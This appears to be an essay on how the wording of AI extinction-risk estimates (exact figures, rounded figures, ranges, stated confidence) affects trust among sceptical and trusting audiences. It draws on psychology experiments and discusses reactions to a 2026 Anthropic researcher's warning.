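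In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as speakers often fear. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website, and added either a numerical range or a verbal statement of uncertainty to facts on subjects such as global warming and immigration. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the sources fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. By that evidence, "10 percent, plausibly 3 to 30" should reduce trust in a speaker less than "10 percent, though it's very uncertain".

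Official bodies had estimated those figures from data, and a small range around one of them still suggests careful measurement. Hinton's disclaimer casts doubt on whether anyone can make the estimate at all. People might trust him less for it or admire his candor, but nobody has tested which.

### One claim written three ways

Suppose a researcher works through a list of steps like Carlsmith's and concludes, "There is a 16 percent chance that AI will kill every human by the end of 2036." The sentence sounds calculated and doesn't show how little evidence the researcher has. The table restates the estimate in each of the other forms.

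| Form | Wording | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | "I'd guess about 15 percent by the end of 2036." | It's short and sounds like a guess | Listeners can't tell how rough "about" is |
| Range | "I'd guess somewhere between 5 and 30 percent by the end of 2036." | The uncertainty is visible and hard to remove | The speaker may seem less expert, and the best guess is missing |
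| Stated confidence | "My best guess is 16 percent by the end of 2036, but the evidence is thin, and a month's work could easily halve that or, less probably, double it." | It gives the best guess, the quality of the evidence and the resilience | It's long, and people will quote only the first half |

Listeners who want to act on the range have to work out the missing best guess themselves, and they may arrive at different numbers. The midpoint between 5 and 30 percent is 17.5. Somebody who thinks in multiples might prefer 12, since 12 is about 2.5 times 5 and 30 is about 2.5 times 12. The researcher's actual best guess, 16, is between the two. The difference hardly matters to a voter deciding whether to worry, but it could matter to an official who needs one number for a calculation.

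Rounding to 15 percent loses almost nothing the official needs, since a month's work might move the estimate to 8 or 32 percent, and a single percentage point is trivial by comparison. But the rounded figure doesn't show that the estimate could move that far, so the official might treat it as settled.

Only the version with stated confidence includes most of what an expert would ask about, but it also loses the most when quoted carelessly. A journalist who shortens it will probably write "16 percent", the claim the researcher was trying to soften. Using "about 15" instead of 16 in the longer sentence would reduce the damage, and Lewis's objection to rounding has little force when the researcher has just said that the number could halve.

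I would choose stated confidence in a paper or in testimony, where people can see the whole sentence. The range looks safer on X, even if it makes the speaker seem a little less expert. Someone could still turn "between 5 and 30 percent" into "up to 30 percent", but only on purpose, whereas they could drop Hubinger's "more than" by accident.

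## How sceptical audiences respond to exact figures

Listeners who already suspect a speaker of lying, or of not knowing the subject, may react differently to an exact figure than other listeners do. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) tested this in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*. They used deadlines and varied exactness by changing the unit, so that "104 weeks" was more exact than "2 years".

### When exactness stops helping

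The first two studies found that units make a difference when listeners have no special reason for suspicion. On a university campus, 267 people imagined that a car dealership had estimated how long a repair would take, and gave the shortest and longest waits they thought possible. The gap between the two averaged 24.8 days if the dealership had said "1 month" and 20.6 if it had said "30 days". Ninety students did the same for a construction project by marking dates on a calendar. The gap was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

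The next experiment, run online, varied the speaker's knowledge. 128 people read that a carmaker would launch a new model in either 2 years or 104 weeks. Half read that the news came from the company's chief research officer, who was known for good project planning, and half that it was a rumour from a car fan website.

| Source | Wording | Likely to launch on time (1 to 7) | Expected delay if late |
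|---|---|---|---|
| Research officer | 2 years | 3.3 | 17.6 months |
| Research officer | 104 weeks | 4.0 | 9.6 months |
| Fan website | 2 years | 3.4 | 17.4 months |
| Fan website | 104 weeks | 2.8 | 13.8 months |

When the research officer gave the deadline in weeks, people expected a much shorter delay, but the gain in the on-time rating was only borderline. For the fan website, chance could easily explain both differences.

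In a third experiment, 65 people imagined a large power cut that the power company promised to end within "4 days" or "96 hours". Some read that the company had been on a *Forbes* list of trustworthy companies for 11 years, and others that it had repeatedly falsified its financial reports. When the trustworthy company said "96 hours", people gave the power a 49 percent chance of returning on the fourth day and a 17 percent chance of returning sooner. When it said "4 days", they put these chances at 26 and 43 percent. The unit made no detectable difference when the company had falsified its reports.

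Zhang and Schwarz (2013) summarise these results as showing that exactness has no effect when the speaker seems untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent. The experiments support this for untrustworthy and incompetent speakers, but none of them varied self-interest alone, since a company that falsifies its accounts is dishonest as well as self-interested.

Some of the other results suggest that a speaker's self-interest isn't enough to make people discount an exact figure. The car dealership wanted the customer's money, and people still took its "30 days" more literally than its "1 month". In the last study, 84 people chose between two GPS devices to rent for a 90-minute hike. When the cheaper device's battery lasted "up to 120 minutes", 57 percent chose it, compared with 26 percent when it lasted "up to 2 hours". Another group estimated how long the battery would really last. They assumed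 that the claim was exaggerated, but they expected 106 minutes from the first wording and only 89 from the second. So an audience that knows an AI company has something to sell might still be impressed by its employees' exact figures, unless it also thinks the employees are dishonest or ignorant.

### No help is different from harm

An exact figure can fail to help a speaker without hurting them. Showing harm would require an experiment in which a distrusted speaker does worse with an exact figure than with a round one.

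The closest evidence on sceptical audiences in Zhang and Schwarz's 2012 paper comes from a rumour on a fan website, and it is mixed. When the rumour said "104 weeks", people thought the launch less likely to be on time but also expected a shorter delay, so the exact figure seems to have hurt the claim's credibility on one measure and helped it on the other. Zhang and Schwarz end by warning companies that a figure more exact than they could plausibly know will undermine the claim and perhaps trust in the company, though they didn't test this.

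Loschelder and colleagues found that precise prices did harm among estate agents, but the agents had no special reason to distrust the seller until they saw the price. Neither set of experiments shows what happens when someone who already distrusts AI researchers hears "16.4 percent". The decimal might have no effect on that person, or it might increase their distrust.

### A model of a doubtful listener

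A simple model with invented numbers shows how distrust could lead to either result. Suppose every speaker is either informed or bluffing. One listener starts out 70 percent sure that a certain speaker is informed, while another is only 20 percent sure. Both think informed speakers are three times as likely as bluffers to give an exact figure.

Suppose informed speakers are three times as likely as uninformed ones to give an exact figure. Hearing one should then triple a listener's odds that the speaker is informed. A trusting listener who starts at 70 percent should rise to 88 percent, and a doubtful listener who starts at 20 percent should rise to 43 percent. The doubtful listener gains more percentage points, so initial distrust alone doesn't make an exact figure lower the speaker's credibility.

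Suppose the doubtful listener thinks bluffers are three times as likely as other speakers to give exact figures. The odds that the speaker isn't bluffing then fall from 1:4 to 1:12, which lowers the probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

A round figure is also evidence, because the speaker could have given an exact one. The table assumes that 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other give exact figures, and that the rest round.

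| Belief at the start that the speaker is informed | Who the listener thinks gives exact figures more often | Belief after an exact figure | Belief after a round figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Informed speakers | 88% | 54% |
| 20% | Informed speakers | 43% | 11% |
| 70% | Bluffers | 44% | 82% |
| 20% | Bluffers | 8% | 33% |

In the third row, a listener who initially trusted the speaker loses much of that trust on hearing the exact figure. Whether trust rises or falls depends entirely on what kind of person the listener thinks gives exact figures, and the starting level of trust affects only the size of the change. This also fits how the estate agents reacted to prices that included the cents.

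The model fits the 2012 experiments less easily, because the benefit of exactness vanished in them, while the second row shows a large gain. People may have started with almost no trust in the fan website. If a listener is 2 percent sure that a speaker is informed, an exact figure raises that to only about 6 percent, a change that a small experiment would miss. Alternatively, and closer to Zhang and Schwarz's own account, learning about the speaker may have changed what people inferred from the digits. A company that falsifies its accounts would say "96 hours" as readily as "4 days", so a listener can't infer anything from its choice of unit.

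How people judge an exact figure may also depend on the subject. Rude (2023) predicted that experts would seem more credible giving single figures for things somebody could know and ranges for things that depend on chance. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks nobody could know the chance of extinction to a tenth of a percent will expect informed people to avoid decimals, and will be in one of the bottom two rows however much they admire the speaker.

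Losing trust in the speaker isn't the same as becoming less worried about AI. Suppose the doubtful listener's own estimate of extinction is 1 percent, and the speaker says 16. If the listener would adopt the 16 from an informed speaker and ignore a bluffer, a 20 percent belief that the speaker is informed gives

0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 1% = 4%

If an exact figure raises that belief to 43 percent, the listener's estimate is about 7.4 percent, and if it lowers the belief to 8 percent, the estimate is about 2.2 percent. Even in the second case, the listener is more worried than before the speaker said anything, though less worried than they would be after hearing a round figure. The estimate would fall below 1 percent only if the listener treated the warning itself as evidence of safety, perhaps by assuming that people publicise this danger to hide a lack of real ones.

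### Picking an end of the range

A range also lets doubtful listeners accept it and then choose which part to believe. This may be motivated reasoning, which *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes as being more likely to reach the conclusions one wants.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies on how people interpret ranges that don't make clear which values are most likely. The topics included climate change and American gun laws, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. People's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought most likely. For example, someone who doubts global warming might read a forecast of 1 to 5°C and assume that 1 or 2°C is most likely. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for people's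 skill with numbers and general reasoning ability.

The effect weakened when the researchers used a graph to make the correct reading clear, and in one case it disappeared, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. The guidance also describes an older experiment by Kuhn, in which people's environmental attitudes helped predict how risky they thought a hazard was. Attitudes were a good predictor when the two ends of a range came from sources with opposite biases, and a weaker one when the range was centred on a best estimate.

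If a researcher gives only a range for the chance of extinction, such as "5 to 30 percent", a sceptic can quote the 5 and a worried listener the 30, and both can cite the same researcher. Adding "my best guess is 16" makes either choice harder to defend. Still, a sceptic who settles on 5 percent has accepted a one in twenty chance that everyone dies. Many sceptics who heard only the 16 would accept a lower figure than that.

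Distrust can push people towards either end of a range. In a study by Johnson and Slovic that the guidance reviews, a government agency gave a range for an environmental health risk, and 22 percent of people focused on the highest value. When the range started at zero, people tended to agree that the agency could be wrong and that the true risk was higher. They seem to have suspected the agency of playing down the danger. Someone who suspects AI companies of the same thing would presumably choose the 30, while someone who thinks they exaggerate the danger to sell their products would choose the 5.

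A graph would be harder to use for extinction than for temperature, because a climate model can produce the temperature curve, while an extinction curve would only show the speaker's opinion. Johnson and Slovic also found that simple graphics helped people notice the uncertainty but made the information seem less trustworthy. A speaker could instead say that the middle of the range is much more likely than the ends.

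It's also uncertain how far the 2017 result extends to other subjects. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans in how often they read data about the pandemic correctly. Even where people's readings follow their beliefs, the reason may not be wishful thinking. Hutmacher and colleagues stress that researchers struggle to separate motivated reasoning from other causes of bias. Someone who has seen several frightening forecasts fail, for example, has a legitimate reason to expect an outcome at the low end of the next forecast's range.

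Teaching people about percentages probably wouldn't help much. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, people who were better with numbers made smaller errors overall, but the link between their attitudes and the direction of their errors was no weaker.

### Alarm or marketing

In September 2026, some people took Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" as a warning from someone in a position to know, and others took it as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale. Precision can't explain the split, since the figure was round. But the model for exact figures also applies to frightening ones, because listeners still have to decide whether an honest expert or a marketer is more likely to give one.

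Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three reasons cynics gave for why a marketer would talk about extinction. One was that an AI described as able to kill everyone sounds capable enough to do office work. Another was that talk of extinction takes up newspaper space that might have gone to plagiarism or water use. The most popular was that a frightened government would ban all but a few large companies from building AI.

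Alexander calls all these theories clearly false, partly because people with no company to promote say the same things. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10 percent or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

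This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about any particular statement, because someone can sincerely believe a warning and also find it useful. In the model's terms, Alexander shows that honest experts often give frightening figures, but a listener also needs to know how often marketers would give them.

The warning's likely effect on the share sale is more relevant to whether it was marketing. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning could complicate the sale, and *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) treated the public's fear as a possible risk for investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the warning was likely to put off buyers, a marketer had less reason to give it, though a cynic could still reply that the marketer miscalculated.

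Later that month, Anthropic included its own warning in its IPO filing, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This shouldn't change either side's view much, because companies list every danger they can think of in such filings so that investors can't later complain that they weren't told.

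Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and few people would give up that much money to make a bluff believable.

Constantin reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. This suggests to a trusting listener that people worry more as they learn more, and to a distrustful one that the people with the most shares are the keenest to talk about doom.

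Zhang and Schwarz tested knowledge and honesty in separate experiments and found that exactness stopped helping when people doubted either one. Coxon's lost shares are evidence of honesty, but they don't address Gold's doubt that anyone has the knowledge to give such a figure.

The words "more than" may have added to the alarm. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Hohle and Teigen on forecasts such as "more than a 30 percent chance". This wording drew people's attention to the event happening and made them think the forecaster saw the chance as rising. But most people also assumed the true figure was close to the stated minimum. If people understood Hubinger's post the same way, they assumed Hubinger put the chance only slightly above 10 percent and thought it was rising.

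### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied the precision of an AI risk figure and measured how sceptical people were beforehand. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which asked an audience for extinction estimates before and after a discussion of the danger. It didn't compare different versions of a figure, and its self-selected audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers.

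A better experiment would first ask people how likely they think extinction is, and how honest and how knowledgeable they consider AI researchers. Everyone would then read the same short warning, with only the estimate and the speaker varied at random. The warning could give no number, "about 15 percent", "16 percent", "16.4 percent", "5 to 30 percent", or that range with a best guess of 16. The speaker could be an employee with shares in an AI company, a former employee who gave up their shares, or an academic with no stake.

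Afterwards, people would give their own estimate of the risk and rate the speaker's honesty and knowledge separately. They should also estimate how often an informed person would give a figure like that one, and how often a bluffer would. The model depends on sceptics believing that bluffers favour decimals, and these answers would show whether they believe it.

Researchers testing how sceptics respond to exact figures would need to measure familiarity with AI separately from distrust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. Some sceptics may therefore have considered the arguments carefully and rejected them, while others may never have encountered them. The first group might react to decimals as estate agents do, and the second as amateurs do.

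If exactness merely stops helping with sceptics, they should respond to "16.4 percent" just as they do to "16 percent", while trusting listeners prefer the exact figure. If it does harm, sceptics should rate the speaker lower for the decimal. Distinguishing between these possibilities could require thousands of participants. An experiment needs about 800 people per figure to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points in responses to two figures, as in the kidney cancer study. Detecting an effect 7 points larger among sceptics than among everyone else takes about 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 in total, to test only two of the six versions.
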